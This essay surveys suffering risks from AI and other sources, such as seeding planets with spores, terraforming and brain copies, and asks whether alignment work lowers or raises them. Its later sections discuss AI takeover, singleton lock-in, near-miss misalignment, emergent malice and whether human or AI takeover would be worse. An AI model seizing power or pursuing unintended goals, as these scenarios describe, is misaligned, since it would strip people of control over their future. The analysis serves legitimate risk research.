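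A superintelligence that could end cruelty does no good if the one people actually build makes paperclips instead. Combining the suffering AI might prevent with the suffering it might cause can wrongly suggest that the good offsets the harm.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats safeguards against extinction separately from the pathways that lead to it, and notes that preventing a dangerous action, interrupting a disaster and keeping the ability to recover each need separate evidence. With s-risks, recovery may be impossible after lock-in, which makes prevention and interruption more important.

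It is clearer to list the sources of suffering and then ask what each kind of prevention could do about them:

| Source of suffering | AI as ruler | AI as tool | Fail-safe design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival firms overwork digital minds | Could ban it | Could check that firms keep an agreement | No help, since no AI has failed |
| A dictator has a loyal AI torture his enemies | Could stop him if it took power first | Helps whichever side has it | No help, since the AI is working as he intended |
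| An AI with unintended goals builds suffering workers | Could stop it if it took power first | Could test designs for signs of pain | Could switch the AI off or limit what it does |
| A near miss creates miserable minds | Could stop it if it took power first | Could check the AI's goals for errors | Could help if the error hasn't affected the trigger |
| Rival AIs carry out threats | Could leave no rivals to make threats | Could help AIs inspect each other | Could deflect threats to something harmless |
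| Wild animals suffer | Could help them if it cared | Could forecast the effects of helping | No help |

Once a singleton exists, failing to prevent suffering is harder to distinguish from causing it, because any suffering the singleton could stop continues only if the singleton allows it. Sotala and Gloor count torture by galaxy owners as caused by the superintelligence that gave them their galaxies. By the same reasoning, a singleton that could help wild animals but chose not to would share the blame for their suffering, even though they suffered in the same way before it existed.

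## Which paths to vast suffering need no advanced AI?

Animals may be suffering on distant planets now, with no AI involved, and people could cause a great deal of suffering with technology far simpler than a superintelligence. Most of these paths would have difficulty reaching Baumann's threshold of several orders of magnitude more suffering than today's (roughly a thousand times or more), because one planet can hold only a limited amount of suffering.

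The evidence on these paths is mostly arithmetic and argument, though research on spreading life beyond Earth also draws on climate models and laboratory tests of hardy microbes.

### Animals on planets nobody has visited

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life. Nobody has seen signs of an alien civilisation, but that is little evidence against animal life without technology. If there are two billion such planets and one in a million has wildlife like Earth's, animals are starving and eating each other on 2,000 planets. That much suffering would pass the threshold without any involvement from people or machines.

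Baumann worries less about natural suffering than about the suffering that agents cause. Nobody has found alien life of any kind, so he sees no evidence that wild animals are common in the universe, and he doubts that a new natural source of suffering on that scale will appear. He concedes that "risk" is an odd word for something that may already be happening, and uses it for the chance that people won't reduce the suffering when they could. He calls the suffering of any animals that the expansion of the universe has put permanently out of reach "lamentable but not worth our attention or effort".

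The suffering of alien animals that somebody could eventually reach needs no AI, but helping them would take interstellar travel and a good understanding of alien ecosystems. People might not manage either without advanced AI.

### Warming Mars

People could also create the animals themselves, for example by terraforming, which means changing a planet until life from Earth can survive there. Mars is the usual candidate, and *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* (Kite, Essunfeld et al., 2026) sets out what scientists would have to learn first.

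The average temperature on Mars is about −63 °C. Giving large parts of the planet a season above freezing would take at least 1.3 × 10^16 watts of extra power, about four fifths of what it absorbs from the Sun today. Kite and colleagues consider heat-trapping membranes for small areas, and mirrors in orbit or engineered particles in the air for larger ones. Changing the climate with particles would take at least about 3 million tonnes of them. None of these methods requires a superintelligence, but nobody knows whether they would work. Even if they did, growing anything in open soil is at least decades away, and building up oxygen would take centuries.

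Mars also has less than a third of Earth's surface area. If terraforming succeeded and animals eventually lived all over the planet, it would add one biosphere smaller than ours. Terraforming would reach the scale of an s-risk only if people repeated it around many other stars.

People who want to warm Mars don't seem to consider animal suffering. Kite and colleagues list several ethical objections: Mars may already have life, its deserts may be valuable as they are, and the effort might do more good elsewhere. None of these objections concerns the lives of animals that might be brought there.

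### A kilogram of spores

Directed panspermia means sending microbes to lifeless planets so that life can evolve there. *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (Tomasik, 2014) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel, who suggested that aliens might have started life on Earth this way. They calculated that a rocket travelling at a thousandth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy within about 100 million years. Frozen bacteria could plausibly survive such a trip, though mice might not.

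Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, warn that people could soon try to seed other planets with life. The space-exploration site Centauri Dreams describes their proposed payload as a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried spores in protective sheaths. The container needs no electronics, because the warmth near a star could make a part expand and open it. Genetic engineering might also make evolution run about a thousand times faster after landing. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg writes that he expects even small nations and rich individuals to be able to afford such a mission very soon.

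Of the paths people could start, only sending microbes to other planets could reach a vast scale with little material. Suppose that one container in a thousand leads to a planet with animals. This figure is invented, and the real one could be zero. A million containers would then produce a thousand such planets, and their contents would weigh a thousand tonnes in total, not counting the rockets or whatever slows the containers down. Because microbes reproduce, nobody has to build a civilisation on each planet. A reader of Centauri Dreams wrote that "A cell is a von Neumann probe", meaning a spacecraft that copies itself.

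The suffering would come late. Without the speed-up, Sandberg expects sentient animals only after billions of years. If evolution ran a thousand times faster throughout, the roughly three billion years Earth took to get from microbes to animals would shrink to three million. That seems too short, since the engineered genes would have to survive millions of years of the evolution they were meant to speed up.

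Sandberg and Soryl disagree about what is valuable. One leans towards biocentrism, the view that a universe with life is better than one without it, and the other towards welfarism, the view that what matters is how living things feel. But they agree on a temporary moratorium until people can predict the long-term results. Sivula (2025), in *Essays in space ethics*, also argues for caution, although he thinks the eventual end of life on Earth gives us compelling reasons to seed other planets. He concludes that panspermia could turn out extremely good or extremely bad.

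If seeding other planets with life is good, waiting to do it loses some of that good. Soryl and Sandberg calculate that the expansion of the universe carries three galaxies, with about a billion potentially habitable planets, out of reach every year. But billions of galaxies remain within reach, and only three hundred of them would be lost during a century of careful thought.

Centauri Dreams calls the worry about suffering "abstract in the extreme" and compares it to asking whether humanity deserves saving from an asteroid, when of course people choose to live. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* answers a similar objection, that anyone who refuses to create wild animals because their lives are terrible should also want to kill the ones on Earth. It replies that you can think it wrong to conceive a child you plan to abandon without thinking that anyone should kill orphans. It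 also argues that the new animals would probably suffer about as much as those on Earth, because pain keeps animals away from danger effectively.

The paper also points out that a civilisation that holds off can change its mind later, whereas one that has created a biosphere can hardly undo it. Before the microbes land, though, there may be plenty of time to reverse the decision, since a container moving at a thousandth of the speed of light would take more than 4,000 years to reach even the nearest star. Descendants with faster ships could catch it, if they knew about it and wanted to stop it.

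Philosophers also dispute whether wild animals' lives contain more pleasure than suffering. The answer matters a great deal to whether seeding planets is right, but it doesn't determine whether seeding them is an s-risk, because under Sotala and Gloor's definition, suffering on a large enough scale counts even if happiness outweighs it.

Tomasik thinks that any civilisation advanced enough to spread biological life would also send self-replicating spacecraft, so most spacefaring life would be digital. But people who can't build a self-replicating machine might still be able to launch spores in a one-kilogram container. He could still be right about most spacefaring life. If digital minds later filled the galaxy, the seeded planets might hold too small a share of all suffering to count as an s-risk under Gloor's later definition.

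### Copies of people working for rival firms

Engineers might learn to copy human brains onto computers before anyone builds an AI that outperforms people. Firms could then run as many copies of their best workers as they could afford. Bostrom imagines that being one of these copies might feel like running on a steep treadmill, gasping for breath, while a timer shows that your next break, in 49 years, will also be your death. The economist Robin Hanson also expects copies to spend most of their time working, but thinks they would generally be happy.

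In both pictures, competition rewards whichever minds produce the most, so the disagreement is about whether happy minds are more productive. Sotala and Gloor point out that Hanson's optimism depends on economic pressure happening to favor wellbeing, which nothing guarantees.

Sotala and Gloor look to psychology for a hint. On average, people never fully recover from widowhood or disability, while the boost from a marriage or a new job almost disappears with time. But slum-dwellers report more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders expect. One woman who had lost two daughters described her joy in her surviving son, who was about to start work at a bakery. Sotala and Gloor caution that people can be satisfied with their lives and still suffer.

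I doubt we can learn much about copies from any of this, because a firm wouldn't copy average people. It could test thousands of volunteers and copy the one who worked best, who might be unusually cheerful or unusually afraid of failure.

Copying brains would require very good scanners and a lot of computing power, but no AI smarter than people. It would have to happen before machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, because firms would then have little reason to use copied brains as workers. In a 2022 survey of leading machine learning researchers, which the Center on Long-Term Risk cites, the median guess for when such machines would exist was 2059. Many forecasts have since moved much earlier.

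An economy of copies might also be too small to pass Baumann's threshold if it stayed on Earth. A human brain uses about 20 watts and humanity uses roughly 20 trillion, so copies as efficient as brains could number about a trillion if they used all that power. That is more than a hundred times today's human population but only about fourteen times the number of land animals people kill for meat each year, and wild animals far outnumber those. Whether a trillion miserable copies would pass the threshold depends on how much animals' suffering counts, and on whether computers can run minds on less power than brains do.

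Digital copies of people could leave Earth more easily than we can, since they need no air or food. They may be the most likely way for people to settle space on a large scale without an AI smarter than themselves. But a trillion copies would include many engineers, who might soon design such an AI.

### Tyrants and sadists

People have always been able to commit atrocities without AI. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* argues that we should expect atrocities in the future because they have been normal throughout history and past societies often failed to recognize their own. According to the article, it would be suspicious if atrocities had ended thirty years ago.

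This is a good reason to expect more atrocities, but an atrocity isn't necessarily an s-risk. A tyrant without AI depends on people who may refuse his orders, and his successors may abandon his policies. Sotala and Gloor consider two ways a singleton could form without a superintelligence, either through a world government or through a gradual process that leads everyone to adopt the same values, and they think neither is likely soon. Even a world government that tormented every person alive would have only eight billion victims, so it would have to last an extremely long time, or spread beyond Earth, to cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

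Better medicine could prolong the suffering such a government inflicts. Besides endless punishment for criminals, Sotala and Gloor imagine slaves whose owners heal them in order to hurt them again. If a state tortured a million prisoners for a thousand years each, they would suffer a billion years of torture in total. The people alive today collectively live a billion years in under seven weeks. The torture would be far worse than most of those years, but the medicine would not add victims.

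Computers could add to the number of victims by simulating beings that can suffer. Tomasik describes virtual wildernesses that nature lovers might build for pleasure, with animals realistic enough to suffer when something eats them. Even a virtual living room might include an insect caught in a spider's web. If a billion people played games in which each killed a thousand sentient characters a year, a trillion would die annually. None of the characters would need to be smarter than a wild animal, and no superintelligence would be involved. Whether this path needs "advanced AI" depends partly on how the term is defined, because the victims would themselves be AIs.

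### Why so many writers start with AI

Earth's size limits the suffering that most of the human paths could cause. The strongest case for centring on AI is that it could remove this limit. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that AI may make s-risks more likely by enabling space settlement, vast computing power in the hands of agents willing to cause suffering, and values that nobody can change afterwards. An AI workforce could grow far faster than a human one, because human workers take decades to raise and train, whereas anyone with enough computers can copy a program.

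The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* makes the more modest claim that creating astronomical suffering is "arguably only possible with advanced technology". Advanced technology is a much wider category than AI, and includes brain scanners and, if Soryl and Sandberg are right, a kilogram of carefully packaged spores.

Another reason for starting with AI is that people may be able to influence it predictably. Most of what we do today has such complex consequences that we may have no idea whether it makes the far future better or worse, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. The Center responds by looking for possible lock-ins. If one lock-in would lead to much more suffering than another, and both could begin soon, people need to predict only which one their actions make more likely. An AI that defeated its rivals and protected its goals could cause a lock-in, perhaps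 within a few decades or sooner.

This argument would favour working on AI even if AI were behind only a minority of s-risks. But it also favours working to prevent panspermia. A successful launch could happen soon and would be hard to reverse, and arranging a moratorium would probably be much easier than solving AI alignment. The stakes may be lower, since the spores might never take hold anywhere.

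### Scenarios nobody has thought of

Baumann thinks we may find s-risks as hard to foresee as medieval scholars would have found the atomic bomb, so most s-risks may be missing from his list. These "unknown s-risks" could involve suffering as an unforeseen side effect, or future agents with reasons for cruelty that have never occurred to us. We might also discover that the universe already contains astronomical suffering somewhere nobody had thought to look.

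Bostrom's warning about vivid examples applies to his own treadmill. The countdown makes it hard to forget, but doesn't make it more likely that anyone will ever live like that. AI scenarios are similarly memorable because writers on s-risks have spent years making them detailed.

How much these paths matter depends on how concentrated the risks are. The Center on Long-Term Risk says its focus on worst cases assumes that a fairly small set of factors will cause a large fraction of future suffering. It compares the alternative to mental illness. If most mental illness has no single root cause, someone who wants to reduce it may have to support many different treatments. If s-risks are similar, preventing those that depend on advanced AI would leave most of the problem in place.

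The Center therefore also describes work that doesn't depend on identifying the right scenario. A preventable s-risk will happen only if the most powerful agents don't care enough to prevent it, so persuading people to take severe suffering seriously might help against all such risks, including those nobody has imagined. Less polarised politics might also help, because a minority who care about animals could win protections for them in a system that rewards compromise. More stable democracies would make it harder for sadists to take power.

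Broad work can backfire. For example, someone who comes to care about fish may decide that the universe should have more of them and start seeding planets with fish. Campaigns can also cancel each other out, as when one group lobbies against space exploration and another for it. The two groups might do better to agree on settling space without creating wild ecosystems, which would give supporters of settlement most of what they want and prevent most of the suffering.

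Unknown s-risks may also involve AI, as a defender of the AI focus can argue. If AI does most of the inventing in future, it will probably invent whatever replaces the atomic bomb in Baumann's comparison. But AI would then be part of nearly everything, as electricity is now, so knowing that a risk involves AI would tell us little about what to do. For example, *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* warns that AI could intensify conflict, amplify harmful institutions and concentrate power, but conflict, harmful institutions and concentrated power all exist without AI.

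### Omission or stated scope?

The three schemes that sort s-risks by AI's role treat these paths very differently:

| Path | Gloor (2016) | Sotala and Gloor (2017) | Leighton and Veldran (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals on unvisited planets | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Wildlife that people spread to other planets | Absent | Absent | Only if an AI spreads it |
| Rival firms overworking brain copies | Absent | Preventable, under bad incentives | Only if the copies count as AI systems |
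| Lasting human tyranny | Only if the tyrant has a superintelligence | Only its endless punishments, as preventable cruelty | Only if the government misuses AI |
| Game characters that can suffer | Only if a superintelligence hands out planets without rules | Preventable, under cruelty-enabling technologies | Only if the characters count as AI systems |

Gloor's blanks are a matter of scope. He was comparing kinds of AI safety work, so he had no reason to discuss spores.

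Leighton and Veldran also limit their scope to "AI-driven suffering risks", but they say the underlying problem is broader, because societies' values don't give priority to preventing suffering. The same failure would lead people to seed a planet with life without asking what its animals would feel, and a government that took the paper's advice about AI would still have no policy on panspermia.

Sotala and Gloor are harder to excuse. Their stated sorting method explains why they list overworked brain copies only as something an AI might prevent. But people spreading wildlife through space fits that list just as well, and they leave it out. The only wild animals in their scenarios are in an AI's simulations. This looks like a real omission, and it matters in practice because readers of their list will look to a superintelligence to prevent such outcomes, when an agreement not to launch the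 spores would prevent this one much sooner.

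## Does better alignment lower the risk of vast suffering?

Alignment research aims to make AI pursue what its principals want. Success would make some kinds of vast suffering less likely and others more likely, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The arguments on both sides rely mostly on theory and guessed numbers, with a little evidence from how today's chatbots behave.

### What alignment could make worse

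Better alignment would mean fewer AIs with goals nobody intended. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks such an AI might run huge numbers of suffering minds to carry out its plans, and might be especially willing to start conflicts. Without that danger, people would have more time to work out how to settle space humanely.

The Center also describes three ways progress in alignment could backfire: AI might neglect some suffering, as ordinary people do, obey cruel rulers, or narrowly miss its intended goals. The Center concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks, meaning good under a wide range of reasonable assumptions.

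Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat the problem of cruel rulers as one side of a dilemma. A misaligned AI might take power from everyone, but a would-be dictator couldn't rely on it to carry out his plans, as he could with an aligned AI. They don't think the dilemma is inescapable, since some ways of aligning AI might not make misuse easier. They consider it an empirical question how much reducing one danger increases the other, and think the answer depends on the alignment methods and the society using them.

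Alignment work might also keep humanity alive. If a misaligned AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to spread wildlife to other planets or overwork copies of human brains, but nobody would be left to help wild animals either. Saving humanity from AI therefore preserves most of the s-risks people might cause, along with the chance that people will prevent some.

An AI that caused human extinction could still settle space, though. Tomasik expects space settlement to increase suffering, so he cares much more about preventing AI takeovers that lead to it than about preventing disasters that would kill everyone on Earth and leave space unsettled.

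For these reasons, the Center says that solving alignment is not sufficient to prevent s-risks from AI. It adds that doing so may not be necessary either, since developers might, for example, keep spite out of an AI without getting the rest of its goals right. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) supports the first claim for AI risk in general, arguing that even an AI perfectly aligned with a fixed target could leave severe risks to society, so people also need political and institutional remedies.

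### Adding up the classes

One way to combine these effects is to calculate expected suffering, which is the amount of suffering in each possible kind of future multiplied by its probability, all added together:

*E* = *p*₁*S*₁ + *p*₂*S*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*S*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of a class of outcome and *S* is the amount of suffering in it. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so alignment work can make one class less likely only by making others more likely.

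The numbers below are invented. The two right-hand columns differ only in how much suffering an AI with unintended goals causes. That suffering is high if the AI's workers and simulations can suffer and low if they mostly can't.

| Outcome | Probability with little alignment work | Probability with more alignment work | Suffering if the AI's workers can suffer | Suffering if they mostly can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
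| AI pursues unintended goals | 50% | 35% | 100 | 10 |
| Near miss | 5% | 7% | 200 | 200 |
| AI serves cruel people | 2% | 3% | 300 | 300 |
| AI serves careless people | 23% | 30% | 40 | 40 |
| Humane future | 20% | 25% | 0 | 0 |

If an indifferent AI's workers can suffer, more alignment work lowers expected suffering from 75.2 to 70 units, but if they mostly can't, it raises expected suffering from 30.2 to 38.5. Alignment work has no net effect when an AI with unintended goals causes about 65 units of suffering. So whether alignment work helps can depend solely on whether these workers would feel anything, which is an open question.

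Other inputs can also change the answer. Suppose the workers can suffer, but cruel rulers cause 3,000 units instead of 300. Alignment work then raises expected suffering from 129.2 to 151, because it makes cruel rulers one percentage point more likely.

The result also depends on which futures become more likely when unintended goals become less likely. In the table, the chance of unintended goals falls by 15 percentage points, but the chance of a humane future rises by only five. If it rose by the full 15, alignment work would lower expected suffering in both versions.

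Finally, a humane civilisation might help wild animals on other planets. Its suffering score could then be negative, because it would remove suffering it didn't cause. In the second version, it would have to remove about 166 units for alignment work to break even. But an AI that mined those planets for metal would also end the animals' suffering, so humane futures aren't the only ones that could have this benefit.

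### Human-inspired AI or rogue AI?

Tomasik has made a comparison of this kind, also with made-up numbers. He compares a rogue AI with a "human-inspired" one, which has goals based on human values. Adding up his estimates gives almost the same total for both:

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and other subroutines | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
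| Projects that humans would consider crazy | 10 | 0 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | 0 | 100 |
| Sadists with computing power | 0 | 15 |
| Wildlife, real and simulated | 0 | 3.2 |
| Making the universe bigger or longer-lasting | 100 | 70 |
| Suffering prevented by unforeseen discoveries | 0 | −50 |
| **Total** | **210** | **228.2** |

Tomasik gives the human-inspired AI a lower figure for experiments because human empathy might make the experiments gentler. He gives it a higher figure for workers because human values may require more minds. A happy simulated life, for example, needs computing for as long as it lasts, while a paperclip needs none once it is made.

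He gives valued simulations a figure of 100 because he thinks there might be an enormous number of them, and some could contain terrible experiences, such as those of conscious monsters in a violent game. He doesn't expect most of them to be horrible.

Tomasik says the analysis has "huge error bars". If unforeseen discoveries prevented 70 units of suffering instead of 50, the human-inspired AI would come out slightly better. Later in the essay, he says his first guess favours the human-inspired AI, which doesn't match his figures.

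Tomasik also says the comparison could change if many rogue AIs would stay on Earth or be "minimisers", which aim to reduce something. An AI with the goal of eliminating cancer, for instance, might prefer a smaller universe. He suggests that for such an AI, the 100 units of suffering from expanding the universe might become 50 units prevented, which would bring the rogue AI's total to only 60. He concludes that if control of an AI is going to fail, a minimiser would be much better than a maximiser.

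He is more confident about copies of human brains. They would have human-like goals and usually want to settle space, so they would be unlikely to be harmless minimisers. He thinks an arms race between unsafe copies would probably lead to more suffering than a slower transition in which altruists had more influence. In that case, people who mainly want to reduce suffering and people who mainly want a flourishing future can support the same work.

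### What would AI want without safety research?

The worry that alignment work causes near misses assumes that AI would otherwise have more or less random goals. One reply compares alignment to throwing darts. The bullseye is the future people want, and other parts of the board include some terrible futures. Missing the board scores zero, because an AI with random goals has no particular interest in minds. Better aim could be dangerous if the thrower would normally miss the board.

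But companies want AI to do what they ask, whether or not anyone researches catastrophic risks. On this view, even their most obvious methods would achieve at least a near miss, so better alignment would mostly bring AI closer to its intended goals. In the table of invented numbers, moving five percentage points of probability from near misses to humane futures would lower expected suffering by 10 units, whichever suffering column is right.

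The experiments on emergent misalignment offer some support for this reply, since they suggest that a model picks up malice from human writing before anybody tries to align it. If future AI is built the same way, it will already have learned about suffering by the time alignment researchers work on it. The experiments are weaker evidence about systems that learn mainly by trial and error in simulated environments, where AIs have learned goals quite different from the ones researchers wanted.

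A sceptic can answer that there is no obvious level of alignment at which further improvement becomes safe. An AI with goals somewhat closer to human ones may want to create more minds, some of which could suffer. It may also be easier to threaten, because it cares what happens to those minds. If the risk rises and then falls as alignment improves, the effect of further work depends on which side of the peak we are on, and nobody knows which side that is.

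Much safety research doesn't try to give AI a full set of human values. Some researchers aim for AI that carries out limited tasks, and others study accidents such as sign flips. Understanding a sign flip in advance seems unlikely to make one worse. Work on learning human values is less clearly helpful because someone might later use it in an alignment attempt that almost succeeds, even if the original researchers would have advised against trying.

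### Who would be worse in charge?

If alignment fails, an AI might take over the world, but a person might also use an aligned AI to do so. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that takeover by AI would be less bad.

Davidson first argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and that people still benefit from both. Developers, he says, can reward an AI for being kind and can monitor its behavior far more closely than anyone can monitor a person's. He thinks current models are nicer, more patient and more honest than most people.

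However, the relevant comparison is between the people and AIs that would seize power, and those AIs could have worse values than those people even if AIs have better values on average. Suppose each person and AI gets a score, with higher scores for better values. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and AI scores follow one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the humans among them would average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6.

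Davidson doubts that we could infer much about an AI's other values from its decision to seize power. An AI could want broadly good things and lack only respect for other people's authority. He also expects power to attract manipulative or callous people.

His most important point for s-risks is that people are more likely than AIs to cause harm out of sadism or revenge. But he also notes that many bad people hurt others to get something, and that a ruler who already has everything might have less reason to do so.

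There are also reasons to think an AI could be malicious. Emergent misalignment shows that developers can produce malicious behaviour by accident, and the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that some training methods might favour AIs that want to harm others. Davidson himself expects future AIs to spend much more of their training on tasks with automated scoring, which rewards getting things done rather than being kind. He thinks this will probably produce an AI that wastes much of the future, which would be less worrying for anyone concerned mainly with suffering.

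In the comments on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, readers disagreed about which worlds to compare when deciding whether to work on alignment. One said to compare the average world in which people control AI with the average world in which AI is in control. Another replied that they should compare worlds where alignment only just succeeds with worlds where it only just fails, since those are the cases extra work could change. In worlds where alignment only just fails, the AI would be more likely to keep some human values. The commenter counted this in the AI's favour, but for s-risks it could be a point against, because an AI with some human values is the kind that could produce a near miss.

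A third commenter pointed out that a brutal dictatorship might one day improve, whereas extinction is final. That is a good reason to prefer an ordinary dictatorship to extinction, but a weaker one if the dictator uses loyal AI to make his rule permanent. If he also enjoys torture, his rule could be worse than extinction, even in the view of someone who cares a great deal about humanity's survival.

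Davidson's comparison covers everything that makes a future good or bad, so it can't simply be used as a comparison of suffering. If an AI killed everyone and filled the galaxy with paperclips, the outcome would be terrible by his standard, but if none of the AI's workers could feel anything, there would be very little suffering after the killing stopped.

### How likely are s-risks?

The literature contains more verbal comparisons than numerical estimates. The Center on Long-Term Risk says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, because most intelligent agents would want to use the future for something other than suffering and because there is no direct evidence of such a catastrophe. It adds that agents pursuing other goals could still cause suffering. Others have argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI.

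*Non-Negligible*, by the Center for Reducing Suffering, says that nobody can calculate a precise probability for s-risks and argues only that the probability is too high to ignore. It responds to the concern that multiplying a tiny probability by a huge stake can justify almost anything. In the standard example, Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $100 and promises an infinite sum tomorrow. One way to avoid paying him is to ignore extremely small probabilities, but *Non-Negligible* argues that s-risks are more probable than that.

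Its main reason is that there are many separate paths to an s-risk. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, for example, there could still be factory farms on a cosmic scale. Suppose there were ten paths, each with a 1% chance. If they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.6%. If they all depended on the same event, so that they happened together or not at all, it would be 1%. Many of the proposed paths do share a requirement, such as large-scale space settlement, so the true figure would probably be in between. The argument also needs a starting probability for each path, and the 1% here is invented.

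The group also points out that tyranny, indifference and nature have already caused enormous suffering, and that future populations could be much larger. These are good reasons not to put the probability at zero, but we can't infer from them how likely each class of AI outcome is, which the sum requires. Even an estimate of the overall chance of an s-risk wouldn't settle whether better alignment helps, because that depends on how much alignment work changes the risk from each class.

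### Acting without knowing the answer

Some s-risk researchers think it matters less than it seems whether better alignment raises or lowers s-risks. AI companies would try to align their systems even if everyone worried about catastrophe stopped helping them, so a few more researchers may make only a small difference, for better or worse. Measures aimed directly at s-risks could have a larger effect, so people could support both kinds of work and still reduce suffering overall.

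Suppose fail-safe measures and better safeguards against cruel rulers halved the suffering in near misses and in futures where AI serves cruel people. With the invented numbers, combining these measures with more alignment work would lower expected suffering from 75.2 to 58.5 if an indifferent AI's workers can suffer, and from 30.2 to 27 if they mostly can't. Alignment work alone helped in only one of the two cases. These reductions assume the targeted measures work, but nobody has tested them against anything like an s-risk.

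The choice also depends on what people may risk for the sake of survival. A common argument for preventing extinction first is that it keeps humanity's options open, because people who survive can think carefully about their values and may discover that something else matters more. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that survival doesn't guarantee this. If people settled distant parts of space before doing that thinking, the distances could make it very hard to cooperate on preventing suffering.

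Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, approaches the problem through the ethics of imposing risks on others. In his example, driving fast to get an injured person to hospital puts pedestrians in slightly more danger, but it may be justified because it could save the passenger from chronic pain. Driving the same way only to make someone's pleasure more intense would be much harder to justify, especially since the pedestrians never agreed to the risk.

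Knutsson sees a similar problem in risking astronomical suffering to bring about a flourishing future. The people who would suffer in a bad future can't consent to the risk, and they probably wouldn't be the ones who benefited in a good future, because the two futures would contain different people. He therefore argues that measures to prevent extinction should generally also reduce the risk of vast suffering, or at least not increase it.

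Many people will reject part of this. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, and he sees nothing bad about a planet staying lifeless, though he counts each death in a human extinction as a disaster for the person who dies. But someone who thinks happy future lives are valuable in themselves will accept more risk to make them possible.

His rule is also hard to apply to alignment because it requires knowing which version of the table is closer to the truth. Alignment work passes in the version where an indifferent AI's workers can suffer, but in the other version it passes only if people combine it with enough targeted work.

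Knutsson looks for measures that avoid this difficulty. One is to help the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences. This would relieve suffering now and might discourage future wars, including wars between powers with advanced AI. It could also lower the risk of extinction, so people who disagree about the value of the future could support it for different reasons.
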